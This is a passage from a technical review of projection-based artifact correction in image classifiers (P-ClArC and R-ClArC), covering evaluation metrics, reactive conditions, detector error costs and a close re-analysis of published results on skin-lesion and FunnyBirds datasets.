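where TP is the number of images correctly assigned to the class, FP the number wrongly assigned to it, and FN the number of its images that the model misses. Macro F1 averages these scores with equal weight for every class. The model that always answers "mole" has an F1 of 95% for moles and 0% for melanomas, which average to 47%.

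On artifact images, macro F1 can instead understate how well a correction works. Bareeva and colleagues used two bird classes, and all their test images with the green box belonged to one of them. One reactive correction classified 97.0% of these images correctly but had a macro F1 of only 49.2%. The F1 for the class with images was 98.5%. The other class had no images, but the model wrongly assigned a few to it, so it counted in the average with an F1 of zero. With no errors, macro F1 would have been 100%. For artifact images from a single class, accuracy is the better measure, provided that the model also does well on the other classes.

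Lu and Ji use worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy among all combinations of class and artifact label. In the example, it is 65% for the working model and 0% for both broken ones. It is a good single figure for comparing corrections, but it is unreliable when the smallest group has only a few images.

### Artifact information that remains in the activations

One might also train a new classifier to detect the artifact from the corrected activations. Even if the classifier succeeds, the correction may still have worked, because the model head may ignore the information the classifier uses.

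In *ICON decomposition*, Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) demonstrate this with a VGG16 that had never seen a certain microscope artifact in training. They tested it on skin images in which the artifact correlated more and more strongly with melanoma. The importance that a linear classifier assigned to the artifact rose to as much as 12% of the total across all tested concepts, even though the network could not have learned to rely on it. Their own method divides the variance of a layer's activations among the concepts and the class labels, accounting for their correlations. It assigned the artifact less than 1% in the last two layers. CAV-based importance scores also remained high, so a high CAV score is not evidence of reliance either.

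Failure to detect the artifact can be equally uninformative. If the projection uses a pattern CAV, the theorem in *LEACE* implies that no linear classifier can detect the artifact in the images used to estimate the CAV. The test therefore needs new images, and preferably a nonlinear classifier as well.

Lu and Ji test whether the original head can still use what remains of the unwanted feature after correction. Within each class, they estimate a direction *u* between the mean activations with and without the feature, after removing part of the variation that separates the classes. They then triple each image's distance from the class mean along *u* and pass the result to the head. In CelebA, where gender correlates with blond hair, one correction method raised worst-group accuracy from 36.7% to 82.8%, but this amplification then lowered it by 28.9 points. A network retrained on balanced data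 lost only 2.7 points. Amplification along random directions had almost no effect, and amplification along directions estimated from shuffled labels had little effect.

Lu and Ji did not test P-ClArC, and their method needs some adaptation for it. Amplifying the artifact before the projection would partly repeat the circular test, because the projection cancels everything along *v*. The amplification should therefore come at a later layer, where the remainder may again separate the two groups. Even then, a small effect would rule out only the kind of restoration tested, as Lu and Ji caution.

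### Common failures and remedies

| Symptom | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions recover when the CAV is added, but not when the artifact is pasted | *v* does not match the artifact's true shift | Estimate a pattern CAV from pairs of images that differ only in the artifact |
| Pasting still changes predictions, although *v* matches the average shift | The shift varies between images, or the head uses the remainder | Try another layer or several directions; otherwise consider retraining |
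| Pasting hardly changes the original network's predictions | The network did not rely on the artifact | Leave the network uncorrected |
| The correction works in one class but not in others | The CAV comes from one class and does not transfer | Paste the artifact into every class, estimate a direction within each and average them |
| The lesion loses relevance along with the artifact | The example images share other features, or the layer mixes them with the artifact | Use paired images and compare other layers |
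| Clean accuracy falls sharply in some classes | Valid features also vary along *v* | Change the layer, separate *v* from known concepts, or project only when the artifact is present |
| Accuracy is high on artifact images, but macro F1 is low on clean ones | The network gives nearly the same answer for every image | Reject the correction and test artifact images from all classes |
| Artifact relevance falls, but pasting still changes predictions | The remaining contribution is enough to decide close cases | Judge the correction by the pasting test |
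| Directions from shuffled labels work equally well | The improvement does not come from suppressing the artifact | Check the labels and estimate *v* again |
| A gradient test shows sensitivity along *v* after the projection | The software treats the correction as a constant | Include the projection in the gradient calculation |
| The artifact's effect returns after fine-tuning | Training changed the layers before the projection, so *v* no longer matches | Freeze those layers and train only the model head, as Delzer and Bender advise |

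## Projecting only when a condition is met

P-ClArC assumes that clean images have nearly the same value along the artifact direction *v*. In practice these values vary a good deal, so the projection also changes images that need no correction.

Bareeva and colleagues illustrate the problem using a classifier that has learned to recognise horses by the hurdles in show-jumping pictures. The user estimates a direction *v* for this artifact and projects it out. But *v* overlaps with the direction for stripes, which distinguish zebras from horses, so the correction may make the classifier worse at recognising zebras. A better estimate of *v* would help if the two directions merely overlap. If the network used stripes as evidence for horses, no estimate would help, because stripes would be an artifact for horses but valid evidence for zebras.

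This overlap also occurs in trained networks. In the ResNet18 backdoored so that a green box makes it predict class 1, clean birds of class 1 also had high values along the box's direction. Lowering those values moved the birds towards class 0, and some crossed the decision boundary. In an EfficientNet-B0 trained on birds with ten background artifacts, Bareeva and colleagues measured a cosine of 0.90 between one artifact's CAV and the mean direction of a class that never contained it.

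### The reactive condition

R-ClArC selects which artifacts to suppress for each image. Let *C* be the set of known artifacts, each with its own direction. The reactive condition is a function *r* that assigns to every image *x* a subset r(x) of *C*. For a horse behind a hurdle, r(x) might contain only "hurdle", and for a zebra it might be empty. If r(x) is not empty, R-ClArC applies the joint projection. The columns of *V* are then the directions of the artifacts in r(x), and *z* is the mean activation of images that contain none of those artifacts. If r(x) is empty, the activation stays as it is. P-ClArC is the special case in which r(x) is all of *C* for every image.

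The algorithm has five steps:

1. Run the image through the network and keep the activation *a* at the chosen layer, along with the prediction.
2. Compute r(x). If it is empty, return the prediction unchanged.
3. Otherwise, put the directions of the artifacts in r(x) into *V* and look up the reference for that set.
4. Project *a*.
5. Run the model head on the projected activation and return the new prediction.

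Every set of artifacts needs its own reference. Three artifacts form seven non-empty sets, and ten form 1,023. Storing the references takes little memory, because the formula uses *z* only through Vᵀz, which is one number per artifact in the set. Smaller sets leave more images to average for the reference.

### Running cost

The second pass starts from the stored activation, so it repeats only the model head. Bareeva and colleagues project after the last convolutional layer. In VGG16, the head after that point accounts for about 120 million of the network's roughly 15 billion multiplications, so repeating it adds less than 1% to the computation. Projecting near the input would nearly double the computation for each corrected image.

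Some conditions need no second pass. If a linear detector reads the same activation that the projection changes, the network can pause at that layer, run the detector, project if necessary and continue. The detector requires one dot product per artifact.

One cannot fold a conditional projection into the next layer's weights. Folding replaces *w* with *w*′ for every image, but R-ClArC uses *w* for some images and *w*′ for others. One could store both versions of the layer, or one version for each set of artifacts, but choosing between them would still be a separate step. The choice also makes the score change abruptly at the detector's threshold. In the two-neuron example, the projection lowers the band-aid photograph's score by 5.88, so two nearly identical photographs on either side of the threshold could receive very different scores.

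### Conditioning on the predicted class

Bareeva and colleagues list five possible conditions. The simplest uses the predicted class and needs only a list of the classes linked to each artifact. For ISIC2019, they linked band-aids to moles, reflections to benign keratosis (a harmless growth), and skin markers to both. When the network predicts "mole", R-ClArC suppresses band-aids and skin markers, whether or not the image contains either.

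Projecting only when the network predicts a mole catches the most dangerous error, a melanoma classified as a mole because of a band-aid. It also leaves unchanged every clean melanoma that the network recognises.

Clean mole images, which make up about half of ISIC2019, are not protected in this way, because R-ClArC projects the activations of all those that the network classifies as moles. In the green-box network, R-ClArC with the class condition projects exactly those clean bird images whose activations overlap with the box's direction.

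The condition also misses artifacts that change the result without making the network predict the class they are associated with. Suppose a band-aid lowers the score for melanoma and the network then predicts another kind of skin cancer. Because the prediction is not "mole", the correction does not suppress the band-aid's effect. The condition can also trigger a harmful correction. If the network mistakes a zebra for a horse, the correction suppresses the stripes that could have revealed the mistake.

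### Detecting the artifact

A condition based on artifact presence needs a yes/no detector for each artifact, and r(x) contains every artifact whose detector fires. Bareeva and colleagues trained linear SVMs on activations from the layer at which they project. They used all the available artifact images, limited the imbalance between clean and artifact images to five to one, and gave the smaller group more weight. The detectors were between 88.6% and 100% accurate on the held-out 20% of images. With five clean images for every artifact image, a detector that never fired would be 83% accurate, so one should report error rates separately for clean and artifact images.

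A detector can find the artifact in images of any class, and it leaves most clean images unchanged. It tends to miss artifacts that look unlike its training examples. Real band-aids in ISIC2019 occur only beside moles, so a detector trained on them has no examples of band-aids beside melanomas, and it may partly detect moles instead. Adding training images from the other classes with band-aids pasted in should reduce both problems.

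The best layer for detection may differ from the best layer for projection. Pahde and colleagues ranked chest X-rays by how strongly they activated a CAV for pacemakers. In VGG16, average precision, which summarises how many of the top-ranked images contain the artifact, was 0.16 at the fourth convolutional layer and 0.87 at the tenth. If the detector uses a later layer than the projection, the network has to run the layers in between twice.

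A stricter condition combines the predicted class and the detector. In the horse example, R-ClArC would suppress hurdles only if the network predicts "horse" and the detector finds a hurdle. This avoids more needless projections, but it also misses every image that either condition alone would miss.

The detector is a filter, but Bareeva and colleagues suppress artifacts along pattern CAVs. The two-neuron model of band-aids and lesion darkness shows why two directions are useful. The filter detects every band-aid but is useless for removing its effect. The pattern removes the effect, but using it for detection would flag dark lesions as band-aids. Deciding whether to project only requires a direction that separates the two groups well, whereas projecting requires the direction in which the artifact moves the activation.

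### Relevance, strategy and expert judgement

Bareeva and colleagues also propose correcting an image only if the artifact is relevant to its prediction. This requires running an attribution method such as LRP on every new image. It would leave band-aids uncorrected when they don't affect the prediction, and it could treat the same feature differently in different classes.

With a linear head, a simple version of this condition needs no heatmap and instead uses the amount that the projection would remove from the score. In the two-neuron example, this amount is 5.88 for the band-aid photograph and 3.92 for the clean one. A threshold of 5 would select only the band-aid photograph, but a clean lesion with a slightly higher value along *v* would exceed it too, because both artifacts and valid features can produce relevance along *v*.

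Pahde and colleagues describe a more selective score. They fit a direction to the hidden neurons' relevance scores for one class, instead of to their activations, and compare each new image's relevance scores with that direction. Each class has its own direction, so the score can separate cases where a concept is an artifact for one class from cases where the same concept is valid evidence for another. They propose the score for finding images to label, but it could also serve as the condition for reactive projection.

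The condition can depend on the prediction strategy, meaning how the network reached its prediction. One method, prototypical concept-based explanations (PCX), groups the images of a class into clusters according to which hidden neurons were relevant to the prediction. A person marks the undesirable clusters beforehand, and R-ClArC corrects any new image that falls into one of them.

Pahde and colleagues used PCX to find artifacts, and their results suggest which ones such a condition would catch. They added static noise to half of the heart recordings in one class, and PCX found a cluster, covering half of that class's test recordings, that relied on the noise. PCX also isolated a brightness change in X-rays that has no particular location. It was less useful for pacemakers, which appeared in several clusters, and one neuron that seemed to respond to them was relevant to most clusters. Marking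 a single cluster would miss many of the pacemaker images, and marking all the clusters would amount to correcting the whole class.

The last proposal leaves the decision to a domain expert, who inspects the heatmaps and other explanations for an image and triggers the correction by hand. An expert can judge unusual cases, such as a faint ink mark that a detector overlooks. But the expert must spend time on every image, and may miss an artifact that heatmaps show poorly, such as slight brightening. The expert also cannot suppress a newly noticed artifact until someone has estimated its direction.

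Bareeva and colleagues tested only three conditions: the predicted class, artifact presence, and the two combined. Pahde and colleagues tested artifact presence again in 2025, on three medical image datasets and the heart recordings. Delzer and Bender left R-ClArC out of their 2026 comparison because it was too recent. There still appears to be no published test of the conditions based on relevance, strategy or expert judgement.

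### What detector errors cost

Suppose 50 of 1,000 images contain the artifact, and the detector classifies 95% of both the artifact images and the clean images correctly. R-ClArC then projects 47 or 48 of the artifact images and misses two or three. It also projects 5% of the 950 clean images, which is again 47 or 48. About half of the projected images are therefore clean, but P-ClArC would project all 950 clean images.

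A higher threshold makes the detector fire less often. For this threshold, the table uses assumed firing rates of 80% on artifact images and 1% on clean ones.

| Artifact images per 1,000 | Correction | Artifact images projected | Artifact images missed | Clean images projected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | P-ClArC | 50 | 0 | 950 |
| 50 | R-ClArC, lower threshold | 47.5 | 2.5 | 47.5 |
| 50 | R-ClArC, higher threshold | 40 | 10 | 9.5 |
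| 10 | P-ClArC | 10 | 0 | 990 |
| 10 | R-ClArC, lower threshold | 9.5 | 0.5 | 49.5 |
| 10 | R-ClArC, higher threshold | 8 | 2 | 9.9 |

With 50 artifact images and the lower threshold, R-ClArC misses 2.5 artifact images and spares 902.5 clean ones from projection. It therefore does less harm than P-ClArC unless missing an artifact is, on average, more than 361 times as harmful as projecting a clean image. That ratio should reflect how serious each diagnostic error is, as well as how likely, because an overlooked melanoma is much worse than an unnecessary check-up. If the projection barely affects clean images, P-ClArC may still be the better choice.

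A higher detection threshold is easier to justify when the artifact is rare. With 50 artifact images, raising the threshold causes 7.5 more misses and avoids 38 needless projections, which is worthwhile if a miss is less than about five times as harmful as a needless projection. With 10 artifact images, it causes only 1.5 more misses and avoids 39.6 needless projections, which is worthwhile if a miss is less than about 26 times as harmful.

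A rare artifact can also make a detector look better than it is. Pahde and colleagues inserted timestamps into a tenth of the diseased-tissue images in HyperKvasir, a dataset of images from inside the digestive tract. At the last convolutional layer of VGG16, the CAV ranked an image with a timestamp above one without it 98% of the time, but average precision was only 0.43, compared with 0.96 at the third block of a ResNet50.

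These counts treat all needless projections as equally harmful, but false alarms often occur on clean images that resemble the artifact. For reflections, these may be pictures of pale skin, which also tend to have high values along *v* and so change the most under the projection. Misses may be less harmful than average, since a faint artifact is harder to detect and probably affects the prediction less.

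False alarms also add up over several artifacts. If ten detectors each fire on 5% of clean images, and their errors are independent, at least one will fire on about 40% of clean images (1 − 0.95¹⁰). Most of the affected images would lose only one direction, however, whereas P-ClArC would remove all ten.

### The toy model

Bareeva and colleagues compare P-ClArC with the class and artifact conditions on their three-dimensional toy data, in which two artifacts occur in Class 1. They drew 500 points for each of four groups: clean Class 1, Class 1 with each artifact, and clean Class 2. The variance in every coordinate is 1 for the Class 1 groups and 1.8 for Class 2. They trained a network with 30 hidden neurons to separate the classes, then corrected the input coordinates rather than a hidden layer. They used pattern CAVs for the projection and a linear SVM to detect each artifact.

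The class condition does not move points that the network assigns to Class 2, so it avoids the misclassifications that P-ClArC caused there. It still projects the clean points of Class 1. The projection removes two directions from a three-dimensional space, so these points collapse onto a line, though the network still classifies them correctly. The artifact condition moves only points that a detector flags, so it also leaves most of the clean Class 1 points in place.

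Suppressing one artifact instead of two also limits the damage from a false alarm. With the same centres and artifact directions as in the earlier calculation, the results for the Class 2 centre are as follows:

| Artifacts suppressed | Class 2 centre afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | (6, 1, 1) |
| Artifact 1 | (5.8, 1, −0.7) |
| Artifact 2 | (5.4, 4.9, −3.4) |
| Both | (5.8, 8, −0.7) |

The second coordinate stays at 1 if only the first detector fires, but if both fire, it reaches 8, its value at the centre of clean Class 1.

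The toy data contain no Class 2 points with an artifact, although those are the points that most need correcting. Adding the first artifact's shift, (1, 0, 8), to the centre of Class 2 gives (7, 1, 9). If the network assigns this point to Class 1, the class condition suppresses both artifacts and moves the point to (5.8, 8, −0.7), where P-ClArC also puts the clean centre of Class 2. Suppressing only the first artifact would give (5.8, 1, −0.7), which is much closer to the clean centre. But the point also has the low second coordinate and high third coordinate typical of the second artifact, so the detectors might flag both artifacts. The toy model shows that a condition can prevent damage to clean points, but it does not test whether R-ClArC corrects the errors that artifacts cause.

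### Conditional interventions elsewhere

Similar methods exist for activation steering, which adds a direction to a language model's hidden state while it generates text. *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (2024) uses one vector to decide whether to intervene and another to change the behaviour, much as R-ClArC uses a filter and a pattern. The method checks the condition once, while the model processes the prompt. If the condition holds, the method can add the behaviour vector at every later step. The paper reports that results are highly sensitive to the settings.

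An intervention can also vary in strength. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) criticises methods that steer every input in the same way, and *GAPS* (2026) describes its alternative as scaling the intervention with the output of a trained classifier. Applied to R-ClArC, this would mean multiplying the correction by the detector's estimated probability *p*:

h(a) = a − p (v · a − v · z) v

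A borderline image would then receive half the correction, and the score would no longer jump at a threshold. But a detected artifact would remain partly in place whenever *p* is below 1. *GAPS* itself applies its condition separately to each neuron at each step of text generation.

For image classifiers, the depth of the correction can also depend on the image. *Inference Dynamics* (2026) traces how information from a visual cue spreads beyond the cue's original location until a local correction no longer works. Choosing the depth for each input worked better than correcting at a fixed depth. R-ClArC uses the same layer for every image, so an artifact that it detects correctly may already have spread too far to remove.

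### What a condition cannot mend

Even a perfect detector does not improve the direction *v*. In the band-aid model, projecting along the filter leaves a detected image's score unchanged, so the correction has no effect. *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* notes a similar problem in language models, where a flawed behaviour vector can give inconsistent refusals even when the condition is triggered correctly.

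With the pattern direction, R-ClArC leaves a clean lesion of darkness *s* with its score of 2*s* but gives the same lesion with a band-aid a score of only *s*. P-ClArC would at least have given both images the same score. The valid evidence in the band-aid image still counts for half as much as it should, and that evidence may decide whether the network recognises a melanoma beside a band-aid. Bareeva and colleagues acknowledge that projecting only artifact images can still alter valid concepts in them.

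Reducing that loss requires a better direction or a different projection. For example, R-ClArC could use the perpendicular CAVs of Erogullari and colleagues. In their experiment, heatmaps from the perpendicular CAV also located the timestamp more precisely than those from the ordinary CAV. In the band-aid model, LEACE keeps the full contribution from darkness, so it needs no condition. With real activations, LEACE is less exact, and a condition could still leave clean images unchanged.

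## Measured effects of always-on and reactive projection

Bareeva and colleagues compared P-ClArC and R-ClArC on three datasets, each with VGG16, ResNet18 and EfficientNet-B0. P-ClArC lowered accuracy on clean images in all nine combinations, usually by a lot. R-ClArC avoided most of this loss, but in several networks it left the artifact's effect in place, and in some it made predictions on artifact images worse.

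The datasets were:

- A FunnyBirds backdoor with two classes of 5,000 birds each. The researchers put a green box into a third of the class 0 images and relabelled these as class 1, so the box came to indicate class 1. The test set has 100 correctly labelled birds per class.
- A FunnyBirds shortcut with ten classes of 1,000 birds each. Half of the class 0 images contain between one and ten of ten particular background objects. Every image in the dataset has at least ten background objects in total, so their number gives nothing away. Classes 0 to 3 differ only in the beak, which makes the objects an attractive shortcut. The test set again has 100 birds per class.
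- ISIC2019 with its natural band-aids, skin markers and reflections, plus a "poisoned" copy of the test set with a reflection pasted onto every image.

In every network, they projected after the last convolutional layer, along pattern CAVs estimated from generated pairs of images.

### How much clean images vary along the artifact direction

The researchers tested the assumption that clean images share one value along *v* by computing *v* · *a* for 500 random clean images and for all images with the artifact. The clean values varied considerably in both ResNet18 networks they examined, one for the green box and one for ISIC2019.

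They also compared the artifact directions with the average feature direction of each class. For EfficientNet-B0 on the ten-object dataset, the 100 resulting cosines range from −0.80 to 0.90, and 36 have an absolute value above 0.5. That network's last convolutional layer has 1,280 channels, and two random directions in a space with that many dimensions typically have a cosine within about 0.03 of zero.

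The highest cosine, 0.90, is between one object and class 2. Projecting out that object's direction leaves only 44% of the length of the class 2 direction (√(1 − 0.90²)). The same object has a cosine of 0.84 with class 7 and −0.80 with class 4, so suppressing it disturbs several classes.

Some of the objects also have very similar cosines with all ten classes, which suggests that the objects' directions are nearly parallel. If so, the joint projection can remove unrelated features too.

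### The green-box backdoor

The table gives accuracy in percent. The class condition holds when the network predicts class 1, and the artifact condition holds when a detector finds the box. In the last column, both conditions must hold.

| Network and test images | Uncorrected | P-ClArC | Class condition | Artifact condition | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, clean | 98.8 | 40.1 | 40.1 | 97.6 | 97.6 |
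| ResNet18, green box | 12.1 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 97.0 | 97.0 |
| VGG16, clean | 98.8 | 59.9 | 98.8 | 95.2 | 98.8 |
| VGG16, green box | 27.3 | 0.0 | 27.3 | 3.0 | 27.3 |
| EfficientNet-B0, clean | 99.4 | 91.6 | 99.4 | 99.4 | 99.4 |
| EfficientNet-B0, green box | 6.1 | 3.0 | 6.1 | 3.0 | 6.1 |

R-ClArC performed best on ResNet18. With the artifact condition, it reduced clean accuracy by about one point and raised accuracy on birds with the box from 12.1% to 97.0%. P-ClArC classified all the birds with the box correctly but misclassified more than half of the clean ones.

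In VGG16 and EfficientNet-B0, no correction removed the backdoor. R-ClArC with the class condition changed neither clean accuracy nor accuracy on birds with the box. Using the detector alone lowered accuracy on birds with the box. Bareeva and colleagues acknowledge that P-ClArC failed to reduce the backdoor effect in these two networks, and they credit R-ClArC with recovering clean accuracy. But the uncorrected networks had the same clean accuracy.

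Artifact relevance fell by about a third or more in every case, including those where accuracy on birds with the box did not improve. Judged by relevance alone, projection would have seemed successful.

### Ten shortcut objects

Here the class condition is met when the network predicts class 0, and P-ClArC suppresses all ten objects in every image.

| Network and test images | Uncorrected | P-ClArC | Class condition | Artifact condition | Both |
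|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, clean | 93.3 | 3.6 | 93.3 | 92.6 | 93.3 |
| ResNet18, with objects | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| VGG16, clean | 91.8 | 4.6 | 91.8 | 87.6 | 91.8 |
| VGG16, with objects | 97.0 | 100.0 | 97.0 | 100.0 | 97.0 |
| EfficientNet-B0, clean | 86.6 | 10.7 | 83.4 | 82.9 | 83.4 |
| EfficientNet-B0, with objects | 97.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

With ten classes, chance accuracy is about 10%, so P-ClArC left all three networks practically useless on clean images. For VGG16, the researchers also varied how many of the objects they suppressed. As the number grew, R-ClArC preserved clean accuracy far better than P-ClArC.

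The rows for images with objects are of little use for judging whether a correction works. All these images belong to class 0, the class the objects indicate, so even a network that relied on the objects completely would score 100%. A better test would add the objects to images of birds from the other nine classes.

### Collapse to a single class

The P-ClArC figures are easier to explain if the corrected networks predicted the same class for every image. Bareeva and colleagues do not report this, but one can infer it from their percentages.

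For the ResNet18 backdoor, all the accuracies on birds with the box are multiples of 1/33 (4/33 is 12.1%, 9/33 is 27.3% and 32/33 is 97.0%), so the artifact set appears to hold only 33 images, all from class 0. That would leave 167 of the 200 test birds as clean images, 67 from class 0 and 100 from class 1. A network that always answered "class 0" would get 67 of these 167 right, or 40.1%, which is the accuracy reported for P-ClArC.

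Macro F1 provides a second check. For a constant answer of "class 0", the F1 scores of the two classes are

F1₀ = 2 × 67 / (2 × 67 + 100) = 57.3%

F1₁ = 0%

Their average is 28.6%, which again matches the reported value. Such a network would also correctly classify all 33 birds with the box, as the corrected ResNet18 did.

The same calculation works for other networks. In the ten-object test, the percentages fit 66 images with objects and 934 clean images, including 34 from class 0. For ISIC2019, *A novel approach toward skin cancer classification through fused deep features* lists 12,875 moles among the 25,331 images, or 50.8%. The table compares the reported clean accuracy and macro F1 with those of a classifier that always gives the same answer.

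| Test and network | Reported accuracy, F1 | Constant answer | Its accuracy, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor, ResNet18 | 40.1%, 28.6% | Class 0 | 40.1%, 28.6% |
| Backdoor, VGG16 | 59.9%, 37.5% | Class 1 | 59.9%, 37.5% |
| Ten objects, ResNet18 | 3.6%, 0.7% | Class 0 | 3.6%, 0.7% |
| Ten objects, VGG16 | 4.6%, 2.4% | Class 0 | 3.6%, 0.7% |
| Ten objects, EfficientNet-B0 | 10.7%, 1.9% | One of classes 1 to 9 | 10.7%, 1.9% |
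| ISIC2019, EfficientNet-B0 | 51.5%, 8.5% | Mole | About 50.8%, 8.4% |

Only VGG16 in the ten-object test deviates noticeably, and its figures are consistent with a network that predicts "class 0" for all but nine of the clean birds. The small difference for ISIC2019 disappears if moles make up 51.5% of the clean test images instead of 50.8%. P-ClArC left the backdoored EfficientNet-B0 with 91.6% clean accuracy, so that network did not collapse.

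A constant prediction after projection also explains why some results for the class condition are identical to others in the same row. With this condition, R-ClArC projects only the birds that the network assigns to class 1. In the backdoored ResNet18, if projection turns every prediction into "class 0", all birds end up in class 0 and the results match those of P-ClArC. In VGG16, projection turns every prediction into "class 1", so the projected birds stay in class 1 and the results match those of the uncorrected network.

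This reading weakens R-ClArC's best result, the 97.0% on birds with the box in ResNet18. If every projected bird is classified as class 0, the corrected network effectively predicts class 0 whenever the detector finds a box. This scores well because all the test birds with a box belong to class 0. A class 1 bird with a box would probably become class 0 too, even though the uncorrected network would have classified it correctly. The test set contains no such birds, so this is untested. The 97.0% also comes from only 33 images, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 84% to almost 100%.

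The clean reference may explain which class some of the networks collapsed to. Bareeva and colleagues took the clean examples for the FunnyBirds directions from class 0 only, and they define the reference with the same examples. P-ClArC therefore sets every bird's value along *v* to the value typical of class 0. In ResNet18, clean birds of class 1 have high values along the box's direction, so this moves them towards class 0.

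With a linear head, averaging the reference over equal numbers of birds from both classes would halve the average shift of the class 1 scores, but it would shift the class 0 scores equally far in the opposite direction. The projection would still remove any separation between the classes along *v*.

The choice of reference does not explain why the backdoored VGG16 collapsed to class 1. With a linear head, a class 0 reference would leave the average scores of clean class 0 birds unchanged, so they would be very unlikely to all move to class 1. But VGG16's head is nonlinear and may respond unpredictably to projected activations. Possibly the reference was averaged over channel maxima but applied at every position, which would push birds towards class 1. This second explanation is a guess, because Bareeva and colleagues do not describe how they applied the direction to the feature map. Neither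 explains why EfficientNet-B0 stopped predicting class 0 altogether in the ten-object test.

Projection does not always make accuracy collapse. Delzer and Bender fine-tuned the model head after inserting the projection and found higher average group accuracy on all nine versions of their datasets. Erogullari and colleagues kept clean accuracy high with their perpendicular CAV. The collapses may therefore result as much from the direction, the reference and the unadapted head as from projecting every image.

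### Natural artifacts in skin images

On ISIC2019, the class condition is met when the network predicts "mole" or "benign keratosis". The table gives accuracy on the ordinary test set.

| Network and test images | Uncorrected | P-ClArC | Class condition | Artifact condition | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, clean | 83.3 | 61.0 | 83.3 | 83.0 | 83.0 |
| ResNet18, natural artifacts | 80.4 | 80.4 | 80.4 | 82.1 | 80.4 |
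| VGG16, clean | 79.5 | 63.8 | 78.2 | 79.2 | 79.2 |
| VGG16, natural artifacts | 78.6 | 76.8 | 78.6 | 82.1 | 83.9 |
| EfficientNet-B0, clean | 85.3 | 51.5 | 78.6 | 83.5 | 84.4 |
| EfficientNet-B0, natural artifacts | 83.9 | 60.7 | 58.9 | 60.7 | 58.9 |

P-ClArC reduced the three networks' clean accuracy by between 16 and 34 points, while R-ClArC with both conditions reduced it by less than one point in each. This is the strongest evidence for R-ClArC in these experiments, because the artifacts are natural and the clean test set is large.

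Macro F1 shows even more damage from P-ClArC than accuracy does, falling from 79.4% to 21.5% in ResNet18 and from 73.2% to 30.9% in VGG16. These values are too high for networks that give every image the same label, but such large drops mean that the networks no longer reliably recognised several of the rarer classes. The clean examples used for the artifact directions came only from the classes in which the artifacts occur, moles and benign keratosis. If the reference came from the same images, P-ClArC gave melanomas and other cancers values along these directions that are typical of harmless lesions.

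The results on natural artifacts are hard to interpret. The percentages are consistent with a set of 56 images, in which each image accounts for 1.8 points, so VGG16's apparent gain from 78.6% to 83.9% is a difference of three images. The artifacts are also mostly evidence for the correct class, as the objects are in the ten-object test. Artifact relevance fell only slightly in ResNet18, from 9.1% to between 8.2% and 8.6%. In VGG16, it fell from 18.3% to 14.5% when R-ClArC used the class condition, but only to about 17% when it used a detector.

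The decline in EfficientNet-B0 is too large to be chance. With the artifact condition, its accuracy on artifact images fell from 83.9% to 60.7%, the same as with P-ClArC. That accuracy matches 34 correct answers out of 56, and the macro F1 of 18.9% is consistent with a network that labels every one of these lesions a mole. If so, R-ClArC would protect the clean images but make the network label every artifact image a mole. It would then misclassify melanomas with a skin marker as moles, which is the error the correction was supposed to prevent.

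The class condition seems to have had a similar effect on clean images in this network. Macro F1 fell by 10.4 points, from 82.0% to 71.6%. Each of the eight classes contributes at most 12.5 points to the score, so the drop is about what one would expect if the network stopped predicting benign keratosis and classified those lesions as moles.

### A reflection on every image

Every image in the poisoned test set contains the reflection, so reactive projection has no clean images to leave unchanged. The reflection indicates benign keratosis, but most of the images belong to other classes. Unlike the natural artifact images, this set therefore tests whether a correction prevents errors.

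| Network and measure | Uncorrected | P-ClArC | Class condition | Artifact condition | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, accuracy | 50.1 | 45.1 | 59.5 | 46.2 | 50.3 |
| ResNet18, macro F1 | 50.2 | 14.4 | 52.4 | 43.8 | 50.2 |
| VGG16, accuracy | 20.1 | 56.8 | 47.7 | 27.6 | 27.4 |
| VGG16, macro F1 | 17.7 | 24.3 | 32.1 | 15.4 | 20.8 |
| EfficientNet-B0, accuracy | 57.9 | 51.7 | 65.7 | 59.8 | 63.0 |
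| EfficientNet-B0, macro F1 | 57.1 | 8.5 | 53.0 | 45.1 | 56.3 |

In VGG16, P-ClArC had the highest accuracy, at 56.8%, compared with 27.4% to 47.7% for the three forms of R-ClArC. P-ClArC would be expected to do well here, since any image that R-ClArC's condition skips is one that needed correcting. But always answering "mole" would give an accuracy of about 52%, and the class condition had a higher macro F1 than P-ClArC. Some of P-ClArC's advantage in accuracy may come from favouring the most common class.

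The class condition gave the highest accuracy of the reactive methods in all three networks. It needs no detector because when a reflection makes the network predict benign keratosis, that prediction triggers the correction. In EfficientNet-B0, however, accuracy rose by 7.8 points while macro F1 fell by 4.1. Changing wrong predictions of benign keratosis to "mole" would have this effect, because about half of the lesions are moles.

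Bareeva and colleagues write that R-ClArC consistently outperformed the uncorrected models on the poisoned images, but in their results ResNet18 with R-ClArC's artifact condition scored 46.2%, below the uncorrected network's 50.1%. P-ClArC scored 45.1%, so projection itself lowered the score here, and a detector that found every reflection would not necessarily have helped.

### Detector accuracy and missed artifacts

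The detectors look reliable on the images held out from their training:

| Network | Green box | Ten objects | Reflection | Band-aid | Skin marker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 94.1% | 94.0–97.5% | 98.4% | 95.9% | 100.0% |
| VGG16 | 90.4% | 88.6–95.7% | 93.4% | 100.0% | 96.7% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 90.1% | 91.8–94.4% | 91.8% | 95.9% | 100.0% |

R-ClArC with the artifact condition did much worse than P-ClArC on the poisoned images in VGG16. It raised accuracy by 7.5 points, about a fifth of P-ClArC's 36.7, and lowered artifact relevance by 7.7 points, about 31% of P-ClArC's 25.2. If the benefit is roughly proportional to the number of images corrected, the artifact detector found only 20% to 30% of the pasted reflections, far fewer than its 93.4% accuracy would suggest. This estimate is crude because P-ClArC also suppresses band-aids and skin markers in every image.

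Bareeva and colleagues attribute P-ClArC's better result in VGG16 to inaccurate conditions. The hold-out accuracies are consistent with this explanation. The three figures for reflections fit a hold-out set of 61 images, with 60, 57 and 56 classified correctly. With up to five clean images for every artifact image, such a set may contain only about ten reflections. The VGG16 detector's four errors could all be missed reflections, which would be about 40% of the reflections in the set.

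The hold-out images also contained only natural reflections, which occur mostly beside benign keratosis, so testing on them could not show how well the detector would find reflections pasted onto lesions of every class.

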